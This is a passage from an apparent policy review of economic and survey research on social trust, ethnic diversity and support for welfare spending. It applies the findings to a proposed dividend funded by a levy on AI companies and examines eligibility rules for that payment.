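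The effect of political mistrust is also uncertain. *The political economy of in-kind versus cash redistribution in Europe* (2025) presents a later model with the opposite result, in which people who don't trust their institutions expect poor public services and so prefer cash. The difference seems to come from where the government wastes money. In Gubello's model, waste reduces total revenue before it is divided, so cutting services doesn't avoid any of it. If the waste happened inside the services instead, a mistrustful person would lose less when they were cut. With Gubello's delivery costs, political mistrust would then raise demand for basic income unless a sceptic expected delivery to cost more than twice what the government announced. The effect probably depends on whether people think their government is worse at running hospitals or at sending out payments.

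### When a few firms pay

None of these models covers a payment that a few companies fund for everyone, as the main AI proposals would. What follows is an inference from the models, and none of the papers makes it. It rests on these assumptions:

- The levy costs ordinary people nothing, whether through prices, wages or pensions.
- Every resident gets the same payment, and nobody can collect twice.
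- The money doesn't replace any other public spending.
- The levy doesn't change how much the firms earn.

Let W be the amount per resident that the firms owe. If the firms avoid a share f of it, and the custodian loses a share c to waste or theft, the payment is:

b = W(1 − f)(1 − c)

In the budget of Algan and colleagues, α appears on both sides because citizens pay the tax and some of them falsely claim benefits. Here firms pay the levy and everyone receives the payment, so α disappears. Uncivic voters have no tax to evade and nothing extra to claim, so they want the same policy as civic voters, and the two peaks disappear.

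The payment now depends on the firms and the custodian. If each resident is due $1,000 but the firms avoid 30% of what they owe and the custodian loses 20% of the rest, each resident gets $560. Each firm's avoidance also matters more than a citizen's, because the budget loses a millionth of its revenue if one of a million equal taxpayers pays nothing, but a fifth if one of five equal firms does. A large firm can also lobby for a lower rate or threaten to leave the country, which an ordinary taxpayer can't do. But five firms are much easier to audit than a million people, and firms can't dodge a levy in shares, like the one in the Sanders bill, by reporting low profits.

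If Algan and colleagues are right that officials are about as honest as the population, α also affects how honestly the custodian handles the money. A dishonest society would still lose part of the money, but through the custodian. An outside auditor would help more in this case than against tax evasion, because it would have one institution to watch instead of millions of people.

Distrust of the government holding the money shouldn't by itself stop voters from adopting the payment. In Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's model, the trust needed to support a tax depends on what it costs households. If it costs them nothing, even a small chance of getting the money is worth taking, because they lose nothing if the government steals it. But distrust makes the policy worth less to them. A voter who sees a one-in-five chance that the government will pay should value a $1,000 dividend at about $200, and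 may not fight hard when a later government wants to cut it.

Distrust should also affect which form of redistribution voters prefer. In *Voter Preferences, Electoral Promises, and the Composition of Public Spending*, a model of competing candidates, voters who don't trust electoral promises prefer spending with certain and immediate benefits, so candidates who promise transfers do better than those who promise long-term investment. With AI wealth, that would favour a single cheque over a long-lived fund.

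Voters may also distrust the government because they think it serves the rich, and this could have a different effect. In *Political Trust and Preferences for Redistribution*, Matsumoto and Kishishita separate trust that the government spends efficiently from trust that the rich have limited influence over it. In their model, the first kind of trust raises the income tax rate that people want, but the second may lower it. Kishishita and Matsumoto (2024) explain why in *Political Trust and Redistribution*, the plan for their survey experiment. People who believe that the rich have little influence see less need to correct the tax system, but they are also more confident that the revenue won't go back to the rich. So a voter who thinks that AI companies control the government could reasonably want a bigger levy on them and still doubt that she would receive any of the money.

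The inference is weaker if any of its assumptions fail. If the levy raises prices or cuts the value of people's pensions, households pay part of it, and distrust of the government can again make the whole plan not worthwhile for them. If Congress can spend the money on either cash or services, as the Sanders bill allows, Gubello's trade-off applies again and political mistrust affects the split between the two.

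Targeting the payment brings back free riding even if the firms pay for everything. Suppose the money goes only to low earners, half the population is civic, and the other numbers are the same as in the worked example. As before, 36% of people claim, although only 20% are entitled to, so each genuine claimant gets 44% less from the same pot. Amodei's income support would carry the same risk if it covered only displaced workers.

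## Comparisons between countries

Countries where people trust one another tend to have large welfare states. The Nordic countries have the highest levels of trust in the world and spend heavily on social protection, while many poorer countries have low trust and spend little. Trust may make large welfare states possible, large welfare states may make people more trusting, or something else, such as wealth or a peaceful history, may produce both.

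### Grammar, winters and monarchs

*Historical trust levels predict current welfare state size* (Bergh and Bjørnskov, 2011) uses instruments to separate these explanations. An instrument is something that affects trust but has no other connection with the welfare state. Researchers first use it to predict how trusting each country should be, then check whether countries with higher predicted trust have larger welfare states. Welfare spending can't change winter temperatures, so if trust predicted from those temperatures goes with higher spending, the spending can't be the cause.

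Bergh and Bjørnskov used three instruments. Bjørnskov and Méon (2013) explain the reasoning behind them in *Is trust the missing root of institutions, education, and development?* The first instrument is whether speakers of a country's main language can drop the pronoun, as in the Spanish "hablo" for "I speak". The economist Guido Tabellini argued that such languages reflect less respect for the individual. The second is the average temperature in the coldest month, on the theory that people in cold places needed help from strangers to survive the winter. The third is whether the country is a monarchy, which may be linked to trust because a monarch is a shared symbol or because only stable countries kept theirs.

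Bergh and Bjørnskov found that, across 77 countries, higher predicted trust was associated with significantly higher public spending as a share of GDP and with lighter regulation. The result held when they accounted for other explanations, including left-right ideology and openness to trade.

The method fails if an instrument affects the welfare state other than through trust, and each of these instruments might. Cold countries are richer on average, and rich countries usually spend a larger share of their income on welfare. Bjørnskov and Méon answer that climate could help or hurt development, so its direct effect is ambiguous. But an ambiguous effect need not be zero. A surviving monarchy may indicate centuries without revolution, which would have given the state time to learn how to collect taxes. Bjørnskov and Méon concede that an unobserved factor could affect trust as well as the language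 and monarchy instruments.

The instruments also overlap. Sweden, Norway and Denmark are all cold monarchies whose languages normally don't let speakers drop the subject pronoun. Researchers can test whether several instruments give consistent answers, but the test is much less reassuring if the instruments share a flaw. These three instruments may mostly separate north-western Europe from the rest of the world, and that region also had Protestant churches, early mass literacy and strong trade unions.

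Even if the instruments are sound, trust may enlarge welfare states mainly by making countries prosperous and well governed, rather than by easing fears of free riding. Using the same three instruments and a fourth, Bjørnskov and Méon found that trust also raises schooling, reduces corruption and makes countries richer. One extra percentage point of trust was associated with 3.7% to 7.5% more income per person.

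Their fourth instrument was a published rating of how attractive national flags are. Flags that show maps, writing or weapons get low marks and tend to belong to younger countries with difficult beginnings. Bjørnskov and Méon added it because the other instruments predict trust poorly among young and relatively poor countries. So most of the evidence in Bergh and Bjørnskov's 77-country sample probably comes from the richer countries.

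### The descendants of emigrants

Bjørnskov and Svendsen (2012), in *Does social trust determine the size of the welfare state?*, predicted a country's trust today from the trust of Americans whose grandparents or great-grandparents came from there, rather than from climate or grammar. On average these ancestors arrived between the 1930s and the years just after the Second World War, before the modern welfare state. Americans of Nordic descent are unusually trusting, as Nordic people are, and across all the countries the descendants' trust explains about 36% of the variation in trust today.

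In samples of around 45 countries, Bjørnskov and Svendsen found that ten more points of trust went with long-run government spending that was higher by 4% to 5% of GDP, about half the gap between France and Britain. Subsidies and transfers, the measure closest to redistribution, were higher by about 6% of GDP, though this estimate covers only 37 countries. When they also controlled for the quality of the legal system, the spending estimate fell below 3% of GDP and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They attribute this to the small sample, in which trust and legal quality are too closely linked to separate their effects.

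This instrument has two problems. First, families pass on more than trust. Algan and colleagues cite research suggesting that attitudes to redistribution also have deep historical roots, so if Swedish emigrants passed on a preference for equality, the instrument would pick that up too. Second, the treatment of Africa is doubtful. The General Social Survey groups African ancestry together, so Bjørnskov and Svendsen estimated Black Americans' origins from slave trade records. But Black Americans' low trust probably reflects slavery and discrimination in the United States more than attitudes in Africa centuries ago. Controlling for world regions reduces this problem but does not remove it.

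Bjørnskov has drawn a much stronger conclusion than these estimates support. He told ScienceNordic, for *Trust creates a welfare state*, that a country as distrustful and corrupt as Greece could not sustain a welfare state. But Greece spends about a quarter of its GDP on public social programmes, according to the OECD. That is a larger share than the United States spends. Greece cut pensions and benefits deeply during its debt crisis, but the system didn't collapse. Bjørnskov's claim may hold for the Nordic model, with its high taxes and generous benefits for everyone.

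### Large welfare states with little trust

Like Greece, several other countries fit the pattern poorly. Algan and colleagues point out that Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy have limited trust but welfare states as large as the Scandinavian ones. If their two-peaks model explains this, spending should rise with trust, drop suddenly once civic voters become the majority, and then rise again.

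Algan and colleagues looked for this drop in 27 OECD countries with a breakpoint regression, which splits the countries into a low-trust and a high-trust group and fits a separate straight line to each. They tried every possible split and kept the one whose lines fitted best, which fell where 35% of people say that most people can be trusted. The table gives public social spending along the two fitted lines, calculated from Algan and colleagues' estimates.

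| Share who trust most people | Line that applies | Fitted social spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low trust | 18.5 |
| Just under 35% | Low trust | 24.3 |
| 35% | High trust | 14.3 |
| 50% | High trust | 20.0 |
| 65% | High trust | 25.8 |

Fitted spending drops by about ten percentage points of GDP at the break. Trying many splits and keeping the best one exaggerates the evidence for a break, because a split can fit well by chance. Algan and colleagues corrected for this by simulating how large a break would appear by chance, and the drop in spending remained highly significant. It also held when they accounted for ethnic division, democracy and income.

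The evidence is weaker than that result suggests. Among low-trust countries, estimated spending rises with trust, but the margin of error is so wide that the true relationship could be flat or negative. The results also depend on the measure. With a score for how generous benefits are, available for only 18 countries, such a jump would appear by chance about one time in six. With the income share gained by the poorest fifth, available for 20 countries, it would appear about two times in five. With so few countries, a handful can change the fitted line, and Germany's place in the low-trust group is uncertain. In Bjørnskov and Svendsen's data, Germany is about 16 points more trusting than France, which would probably put Germany above the break.

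The break also came at a higher level than the model predicts, at 64% rather than half the population, when Algan and colleagues measured civic spirit directly by the share of people who say it is never justifiable to claim benefits one isn't entitled to. People may claim to be more honest than they are, which would explain part of the gap. But a simpler explanation for the five countries' high spending is that all of them built their welfare states around insurance contributions and now pay large pensions to ageing populations. As Algan and colleagues note, these systems are as large as the Nordic ones but don't redistribute very much from rich to poor. So the five countries are good evidence that a big welfare state can exist without much trust, but weaker evidence that a very redistributive one can.

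Bjørnskov and Svendsen suggest another answer, that low-trust countries can spend heavily only for a while. In their data, every six-point fall in trust goes with a credit rating one step lower. Yet Austria, France and Germany still had Standard & Poor's top rating in December 2011, the date of the ratings in the study.

### Whether welfare states create trust

The opposite theory is that welfare states make people trusting. Rothstein and the political scientist Dietlind Stolle argued that the way officials treat people affects how much those people trust strangers. A universal programme treats everyone alike, but a means test limits a benefit to people below some income. Officials then have to look for cheats and claimants have a reason to hide what they earn, which teaches both to be suspicious.

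In *All for All*, Rothstein and Uslaner (2006) blamed low trust on governments that do too little about inequality. They described a "social trap" in which trust can't grow while inequality is very high, and a distrustful public won't support the universal policies that would reduce inequality. If the trap exists, the United States can't wait for trust to recover before it shares AI wealth. Byrne's case for an early dividend as a way to close the trust gap depends on part of this theory being true.

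Bergh and Bjørnskov doubt that welfare states raise trust. An early version of their study, *Historical Trust Levels Predict Current Welfare State Design* (2009), left room for universal benefits to raise trust, though they thought trust mainly shaped the welfare state. *Trust, Welfare States and Income Equality* (2013) tested both directions with a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once and lets each factor influence the others. Trust made incomes more equal, both before and after taxes and benefits. Larger welfare states also made incomes after tax more equal, but neither their size nor the equality they produced seemed to affect trust. *Inequality and Trust Dynamics* (2019) argues instead that small income differences create trust, which then supports a larger welfare state and reduces the differences further. Both views are consistent with the same differences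 between countries, so studies of change over time are more useful for choosing between them.

*Welfare-state selectivity, universality, and social trust in Europe, 2002–2019* (Mewes, 2024) uses the European Social Survey and official spending data from 30 countries to test whether trust changed when spending did. It compares each country with itself over time, so fixed differences between countries, such as climate, language and distant history, can't explain the results. Trust didn't change with total spending, means-tested spending or spending without a means test. If universal benefits built trust and means tests reduced it within a decade or so, some sign of this should have appeared in the data.

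Mewes found an exception in health care. Trust fell in countries that spent more on means-tested health care and rose in those that spent more on health care for everyone. He argues that the public sees sick people as deserving and unemployed people as undeserving, so how the state treats the sick matters more. This is plausible, but he tested several kinds of spending, so one of them was fairly likely to show a pattern by chance. Health reforms may also have coincided with economic crises that affected trust in other ways.

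Swedes who moved abroad provide another test of whether universal welfare states build trust. Those who live in such states are slightly more trusting than those elsewhere. But the gap doesn't grow the longer they stay, and it nearly disappears once researchers account for income inequality. Equality may therefore matter more than universal rules, which is closer to Rothstein and Uslaner's argument than to Rothstein and Stolle's. A universal AI dividend might still be popular, but there is little reason to expect it to restore trust within a few years.

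### Universal and targeted benefits

In 1998 the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme made a different case for universal benefits. They argued that countries that aim their benefits at the poor end up doing less for them, and they called this the paradox of redistribution.

The Sanders fund might pay out $350 billion in a year. Congress could give everyone about $1,000, or give only the poorest fifth of the population about $5,100 each. A universal scheme therefore needs a budget five times as large to do as much for the poorest fifth. Korpi and Palme claimed that universal schemes often do have much larger budgets, because middle-class voters defend a system that pays them too. In data from the mid-1980s for eleven rich countries, those that targeted benefits at the poor the least generally redistributed the most.

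The pattern has not held up well. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy repeated the comparison with later data and found that the link between targeting and redistribution had faded by the 2000s. Comparisons that include developing countries support part of the claim. Poverty is lower where benefits are universal and where they make up more of household income, but targeting by itself is not associated with more poverty or smaller benefits. People express less support for redistribution where benefits are more targeted, as Korpi and Palme would expect.

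Their argument also applies less directly to an AI windfall. Middle-class voters enlarge an ordinary welfare state by agreeing to pay more tax, whereas the amount raised by a levy on AI companies depends mainly on the companies' profits or share prices. Making the payment universal could still help it survive, since a later government that cancelled it would take money from every voter.

### American spending as trust fell

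Between 1972 and 2018, the share of Americans who trust most people fell by 12 percentage points. If Bjørnskov and Svendsen's estimate applied to changes over time, a fall of that size would eventually reduce government spending by 5% to 6% of GDP. But federal payments to individuals, which include Social Security pensions, health insurance and food aid, rose from about 8% of GDP in 1972 to about 15% in 2019, according to the federal budget's historical tables. The OECD's figures for social spending, which also count spending by the states, show a rise from about 13% of GDP in 1980 to about 18% in 2019.

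Much of this growth came from an ageing population and more expensive health care, which would have raised spending whatever the level of trust. A more trusting United States might have spent even more. But anyone who argues that falling trust holds back the welfare state has to explain why the American welfare state grew by more than a third, relative to the economy, while trust fell.

One answer is that the loss of trust affected only some programmes. Algan and colleagues cite the political scientist Marc Hetherington, who argues that falling trust in government, not in strangers, was central to the decline of progressive policy. In his account, distrust matters most when voters have to pay for a programme that benefits other people. Retired people feel that they earned their Social Security and can see it arrive, so they don't need much trust in the federal government to defend it. Cash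 aid to poor parents has no such protection, and in 1996 Congress replaced the guarantee of aid with grants to the states, with work requirements and time limits.

The rest of the US record fits Hetherington's argument less well. Health insurance for the poor, food aid and tax credits for low-paid workers all grew over the same decades. Congress passed a large expansion of health coverage in 2010 and sent cheques to most households in 2020 and 2021, when fewer than a third of Americans trusted the federal government. Low trust may have made benefits for poor people without jobs harder to sustain, but it did not prevent redistribution in general. Racial attitudes could instead explain how cash aid was treated.

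Scandinavia shows the opposite pattern. Bjørnskov and Svendsen note that trust in Denmark and Sweden has risen since the early 1980s, while both countries cut back central parts of their welfare states. They use this as evidence against Rothstein, whose view implies that a shrinking welfare state should have reduced trust. But it counts equally against the idea that rising trust soon enlarges the welfare state.

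### What a fall in trust would do in one country

The strongest comparisons between countries treat trust as constant. *Does Big Government Hurt Growth Less in High-Trust Countries?*, a study of 66 countries by Bergh and Bjørnskov, gives each country one trust score for the whole period from 1970 to 2015. Researchers usually study change by giving each country its own baseline, called a fixed effect, and measuring departures from it. With only one trust score per country, there are no departures to measure and the baseline absorbs any effect of trust, so the study had to rely mainly on differences between countries.

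Treating trust as constant may be a reasonable simplification for most countries, because trust changes slowly compared with the gap between countries such as Sweden and Brazil. Bjørnskov and Méon acknowledge that it is questionable for the United States, where trust fell in the 1970s and 1980s. Their instruments for trust, pronoun rules and winter temperatures, make the problem worse. Neither has changed much since 1972, so the part of trust that they predict cannot include the American decline. The 77-country result compares societies that have differed for centuries, so it can't show how a trusting society behaves after it loses some of its trust.

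The breakpoint regression is even harder to read as a forecast. American trust fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, which took it across the break. If the fitted lines described changes within one country, American social spending would have fallen slightly at first and then jumped by about ten points of GDP. In the OECD's figures, it rose by only about five points between 1980 and 2019.

Mewes's study is probably the closest to the right test, although he designed it to look for an effect of spending on trust. If a fall in trust quickly reduced spending, the two should have moved together within the 30 countries, and overall they didn't. But trust moved little in most European countries between 2002 and 2019, and a parliament might take longer than that to respond. His result is therefore evidence against a fast effect but not against one that takes a generation.

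Governments in all these samples pay for their welfare states largely through taxes on the general population, a difficulty that adding more countries would not solve. The studies' findings on the risks of low trust therefore apply most directly to a basic income funded the same way, and less directly to a payment funded by AI companies.

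## Studies of ethnic diversity and group loyalty

Some economists think that ethnic division keeps welfare states small because people share less with those they see as outsiders. On this view, a voter may believe that every claimant is honest and still not want to pay for people she doesn't regard as her own. If they are right, Americans could regain their trust in one another and still refuse to share AI wealth with some of the people who live among them.

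### Race and welfare in the United States

Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2001), in *Why Doesn't the United States Have a European-Style Welfare State?*, argued that race is one of the main reasons American benefits are low. In 1995 the United States spent about 16% of GDP on social programmes, compared with about 25% in the European Union. A gap already existed in 1870, when European governments spent three times as large a share of GDP on subsidies and transfers as the United States did, although both spent very little.

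Alesina and colleagues compared social spending across 55 countries with racial fractionalisation, the probability that two randomly chosen residents are of different races. An increase in that probability from zero to a half was associated with social spending about 3.8% of GDP lower, after controlling for income, age structure, region and voting system. That is well under half the gap in social spending between America and Europe. A similar measure based on language had no clear effect with the same controls. Belgium has a deep language divide and a large welfare state, so the number of groups in a country probably matters less than how they relate to each other.

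Race might matter so much in America partly because Black Americans are more likely to be poor. In 1999, 23.6% of Black Americans were poor, compared with 7.7% of non-Hispanic white Americans, and Alesina and colleagues knew of no European country with a minority as poor relative to everyone else. Any American programme for the poor therefore moves money across racial lines, which gives white voters who dislike that a reason to oppose it.

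The clearest figures come from the fifty states, which set their own benefit levels for cash aid to poor families. Alesina and colleagues found that in 1990, among states with the same median income, each additional percentage point of Black residents was associated with a maximum benefit $6.92 a month lower for a family of three. By that estimate, a state that was 30% Black would pay poor families, including white ones, about $173 a month less than an equally rich state that was 5% Black. The maximum in most states was then a few hundred dollars a month.

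Most of the states with large Black populations are in the South, where, according to the same study, poll taxes and literacy tests kept poor people of both races from voting. Low benefits there may result as much from who could vote as from how voters felt about their neighbours. The survey evidence is also weaker than the state figures would suggest. Among white respondents to the General Social Survey, support for welfare spending was barely lower in states with more Black residents, and the difference could easily be chance. White respondents who had recently had a Black dinner guest at home scored about 0.04 higher on a scale from 0 (spend less) to 1 (spend more). Black respondents scored 0.23 higher than everyone else. Alesina and colleagues suspect that some white respondents hid their views, which is possible but hard to check.

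In *Group Loyalty and the Taste for Redistribution*, Luttmer (2001) used the General Social Survey to examine how people's support for welfare varied with who received it in their area. People supported welfare less when more of their neighbours received it, and more when a larger share of those recipients were of their own race. When more Black residents were on welfare, non-Black respondents wanted to spend less, while Black respondents' views hardly changed. When more non-Black residents were on welfare, Black respondents wanted to spend less, while non-Black respondents' views hardly changed. Luttmer also checked the survey answers against how people voted on cuts to welfare benefits.

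Both effects were stronger where most recipients were out of work or unmarried mothers. This suggests group loyalty and fear of free riding are hard to separate in practice. In the World Values Survey, 60% of Americans said that the poor are lazy, compared with 26% of Europeans. A voter who thinks this mainly about poor people of another race will say she objects to cheating, and she may believe that is her reason.

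### Refugees in Swedish towns

Studies like Luttmer's are difficult to interpret because people choose where to live, and someone who likes generous welfare may be happier to live near people who receive it. A Swedish policy came closer to an experiment. Between 1985 and 1994, the government placed newly arrived refugees in municipalities across the country instead of letting them settle where they liked, mainly to stop them concentrating in the big cities.

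Dahlberg, Edmark and Lundqvist (2012), in *Ethnic Diversity and Preferences for Redistribution*, matched these refugee placements to election surveys that interviewed the same people twice, three years apart. They used the placements as an instrument for the share of immigrants in each municipality, counted mostly as citizens of non-OECD countries. Survey respondents used a five-point scale to rate a proposal to cut social benefits.

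When that share rose by one percentage point, support for benefits fell by about 0.35 points on the five-point scale. The working-paper version by Dahlberg and colleagues shows that the drop came mostly from the top fifth of earners, whose support fell by about 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 among everyone else. Placements had no visible effect on opinions about nuclear power or private health care, and they were unrelated to trends in support for benefits before the programme began. Both checks make a coincidence less likely.

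Nekby and Pettersson-Lidbom (2017), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Ethnic Diversity and Preferences for Redistribution*, object to almost every step of the original study. The survey also asked about shrinking the public sector and about financial support for immigrants' own culture, and neither question gave a significant result. The original study kept only people who answered twice, so its sample contained 1,917 people even though the surveys had 9,620 usable responses. It measured refugee placements by government grants to municipalities, which arrived late and also covered people outside the programme, so Nekby and Pettersson-Lidbom instead collected the numbers of refugees that municipalities had contracted to take.

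The estimates from the 2015 manuscript by Nekby and Pettersson-Lidbom show how much these choices matter. Only the first one differs significantly from zero.

| Who is in the sample | Measure of placements | Effect of one more point of immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,917 people interviewed twice | Grants | −0.35 |
| The same people, weighted to match local populations | Grants | −0.18 |
| All 9,620 responses | Grants | −0.11 |
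| 1,917 people interviewed twice | Contracts | −0.22 |
| All 9,620 responses | Contracts | +0.06 |

In a first reply, Dahlberg, Edmark and Lundqvist (2013) rejected both the contracts and the larger sample. They agreed that country of birth is a better definition of an immigrant than citizenship, and reported that using it barely changed their result. In their published reply (Dahlberg, Edmark and Berg 2017; Berg is Lundqvist's new name), they defended the estimates for the people they studied but conceded that they should have said more about whether the findings apply to anyone else.

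The larger sample is more convincing because it represents Swedish voters better and gives more precise estimates. But finding no effect doesn't prove there is none. With grants as the measure, the margin of error in the full sample runs from about −0.27 to +0.05, which rules out the original estimate but not a moderate negative effect. The original estimate is also hard to reconcile with later events. Sweden's foreign-born share has roughly doubled since the mid-1990s, to about a fifth of the population. If each percentage point had lowered support for benefits by 0.35 points, average support would have fallen by more than three points on a scale from one to five. Support for the Swedish welfare state has not fallen by anything close to that much.

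### Seventy-three teams and one question

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test of how much such results depend on the researcher. They gave 73 teams the same immigration figures and the same survey data, collected in 31 mostly rich countries between 1985 and 2016. Each team tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. Every researcher who finished would be a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

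The teams produced 1,253 usable estimates. A little over half were indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams reached separate verdicts on the number of immigrants and the rate of arrivals, so there were 89 verdicts in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and concluded in 12 that the data couldn't test it. No two models were identical. The 107 choices that Breznau and colleagues could compare, such as which countries to include and how to measure attitudes, explained less than a quarter of the differences in results, and the teams' expertise didn't account for the differences either.

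So a single study of this kind is weak evidence, whether it supports or rejects the hypothesis. A reader who saw only one of the 23 supporting conclusions, or only one of the 54 rejections, would think the question was settled. The same caution applies to comparisons of trust and welfare spending between countries, because nobody has given those data to seventy other teams to analyze.

Most of the estimates still lie in a narrow range around zero, as Engzell (2023) points out in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*. He adds that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since immigration needn't affect attitudes to pensions and attitudes to housing in the same way, and he doubts that such data can establish cause and effect. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, mostly agree, but answer that they weren't trying to find the best test of the hypothesis. Engzell's first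 point is the most useful for the question of redistribution, because if immigration usually had a large effect on support for the welfare state, so many competent teams would probably have found it.

In 2026 a dispute began over whether the researchers' politics had affected their results. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) compared the same estimates with the views on immigration law that the researchers had stated beforehand. Of the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and significant, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. The groups' average estimates were close, and differed widely only after Borjas and Breznau accounted for the teams' academic disciplines.

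Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reply that a coding error in effect dropped 80 estimates by four teams, all of which went against the theory, and that the link is no longer significant once they are restored. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reject the criticism. A finding that can depend on four of 71 teams isn't secure, but the suspicion of ideological bias is reasonable, and it applies to people on both sides of the immigration debate.

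### What people think about immigrants

The 73 teams used actual immigration figures, but voters respond to how many immigrants they think there are. For *Immigration and Redistribution*, the economists Alberto Alesina, Armando Miano and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed people in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States. In every country, people greatly overestimated the number of immigrants. Americans thought legal immigrants made up about 36% of the population, when the true figure was about 10%. Respondents also thought immigrants were poorer, less educated and more dependent on benefits than they were.

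Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva then randomly assigned some respondents to answer questions about immigrants before the questions about redistribution, and the others to answer them in the reverse order. Answering the questions about immigrants first made people want less redistribution and give less to charity from money they might win in the survey. Telling people how hard immigrants work raised support for redistribution, but not among those whom the survey had already led to think about immigrants in detail. Support for redistribution was related much more to what people believed about immigrants, such as where they came from and whether they worked, than to how many they thought there were.

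This may be why the 73 teams found so little. If beliefs about immigrants matter more than numbers, two countries with equal immigration could react differently, depending on what their politicians and newspapers say. It also means the effect can appear quickly, in the middle of a campaign. But the experiment measured answers given minutes after the prompt, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts.

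Diversity could also reduce redistribution indirectly, by making people trust strangers less. In 2020, the political scientists Peter Thisted Dinesen and Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and the sociologist Merlin Schaeffer combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies of diversity and trust. On average, trust was lower where diversity was higher, but the correlation was very weak, at about −0.03, which accounts for around a tenth of one percent of the differences in trust between people. The link was stronger for trust in neighbours and when researchers measured diversity in the immediate neighbourhood. The effect on trust in strangers is too small to explain the fall in trust from 46% to 34% in the United States. Trust also rose in Denmark and Sweden while immigration made both countries much more diverse.

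### Whether politics decides

The political scientist Keith Banting and the philosopher Will Kymlicka argue that diversity's effect on solidarity depends largely on institutions and political leaders. Their edited volume *Multiculturalism and the Welfare State* (2006) compares rich democracies by how far governments had adopted policies that recognise minorities, such as funding for ethnic organisations. Welfare states had not eroded any faster in the countries that adopted more of these policies. Their later book *The Strains of Commitment* (2017) examines how parties, unions and public institutions build solidarity in diverse societies.

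Canada is their best example, with a high foreign-born share and public health care that voters strongly defend. But Canada selects many of its immigrants for their skills, so they are less likely to be poor, and an ocean separates it from most of the people who might want to come. Banting's own work with the political scientists Stuart Soroka and Richard Johnston also qualifies the argument. They found that countries with many immigrants had no more trouble sustaining social spending than countries with few, but that spending grew more slowly where the immigrant share rose fastest.

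Alesina and colleagues also give institutions a large role. Proportional representation helped socialist parties grow in Europe, but the United States doesn't have it, and American courts struck down early attempts at redistribution, including an income tax. The researchers found that countries with newer constitutions spend more on social programmes, with a correlation of 52% across sixteen rich countries. The correlation falls to 9.5% if Belgium and the Netherlands, whose constitutions are formally old, are added and countries aren't weighted by population. The researchers doubt that different electoral rules alone would have given America a French or Swedish welfare state, because the rules partly reflect the country's divisions.

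Parties can also link immigration and redistribution when voters don't. As Dahlberg and colleagues explain, if the parties that want less immigration also want less redistribution, a voter who cares only about reducing immigration ends up voting for smaller benefits. Immigration could therefore shrink the welfare state even if nobody became less generous. The effect could reverse if an anti-immigration party campaigned for generous benefits for citizens only, as several European parties of the radical right now roughly do.

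Overall, the evidence supports Banting and Kymlicka on immigration, where the effect is usually small and varies from place to place. It supports them less on American cash aid, which went only to poor people, many of whom voters saw as belonging to another race.

### Who would count as a recipient

An AI dividend paid to every resident would avoid much of this problem. Luttmer's respondents reacted to the people they saw on welfare, and a universal payment would leave no separate group on welfare. If Congress instead gave the whole payout to the poorest fifth, the racial makeup of the recipients would be closer to that of people on the old cash aid. In 1999, non-Hispanic white Americans were 71% of the population but only 46% of the poor.

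"Everyone" still needs a definition. OpenAI's plan covers citizens, while the $1,023 estimate for the Sanders dividend covers all residents. The government's $1,000 deposit into Trump Accounts goes only to citizens born from 2025 to 2028. The table divides the same $350 billion under four rules. It assumes 342 million residents, including roughly 73 million children and 23 million noncitizens. About 2 million people are in both groups.

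| Who qualifies | Payment each | Family of two citizen parents and two citizen children | Family of two non-citizen parents and two citizen children |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | $1,023 | $4,092 | $4,092 |
| All citizens | $1,097 | $4,388 | $2,194 |
| Adult residents | $1,301 | $2,602 | $2,602 |
| Adult citizens | $1,411 | $2,822 | $0 |

Excluding non-citizens would give each citizen only $74 more a year. Excluding children would have a much larger effect, costing the citizen family of four $1,490. Yet the evidence on group loyalty suggests that politicians will fight much harder over excluding non-citizens, because that argument is about who belongs. If the experiment by Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva is a guide, the fight could lower support for the whole dividend, even among citizens who would gain from it.

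Who should get a share of the wealth depends partly on the reason for sharing it. If the public deserves a share because its writing trained the models, as Sanders argues, a foreign student in Ohio who has posted online for ten years has the same claim as a citizen, and so do people who have never been to the United States. Byrne's argument from public assets better supports paying taxpayers and residents. A promise of a share in the nation's wealth suggests paying citizens. If a bill doesn't specify which reason applies, whoever writes the eligibility rules will decide.

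Congress has already argued over whether to give cash to non-citizens. Its 1996 welfare law barred most new legal immigrants from federal cash aid for their first five years. In March 2020 it approved cheques of up to $1,200 per adult, with a rule meant to exclude some non-citizens. The rule also excluded some citizens, because married couples who filed their taxes jointly usually got nothing if one spouse had no Social Security number. Congress dropped the rule that December and let the spouses who had numbers claim the first cheque too.

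A citizenship or residence test also brings back some of the checking that a universal payment avoids. It is much easier to run than an income test, because people's status rarely changes and they can't qualify by earning less. But officials would need documents that some citizens don't have, and voters could again suspect claimants of fraud.

The obvious compromise is to require a few years' legal residence before people can receive the payment. This addresses the fear that people will move to the country to collect the money. That fear is far-fetched for a payment of about $1,000 a year but reasonable for a basic income of $1,000 a month. The larger the payment, the more voters will care about immigration rules, and the harder it will be to include recent arrivals.

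## Attitude surveys on benefits and basic income

Unlike comparisons between countries, surveys of individuals can show whether the people who distrust others are the same people who oppose redistribution. A country could have low trust and a small welfare state even if its most distrustful citizens supported benefits the most. In these surveys, people who trust others are somewhat more supportive of ordinary tax-funded benefits, but support for basic income does not follow this pattern.

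### Trust and the welfare state

In *Interpersonal trust and welfare state support*, Daniele and Geys (2015) analysed the 2008-09 round of the European Social Survey and found that people who trusted others were more likely to support the welfare state, even after controlling for trust in institutions. This seemed to be partly because trusting people expected others not to misuse the system.

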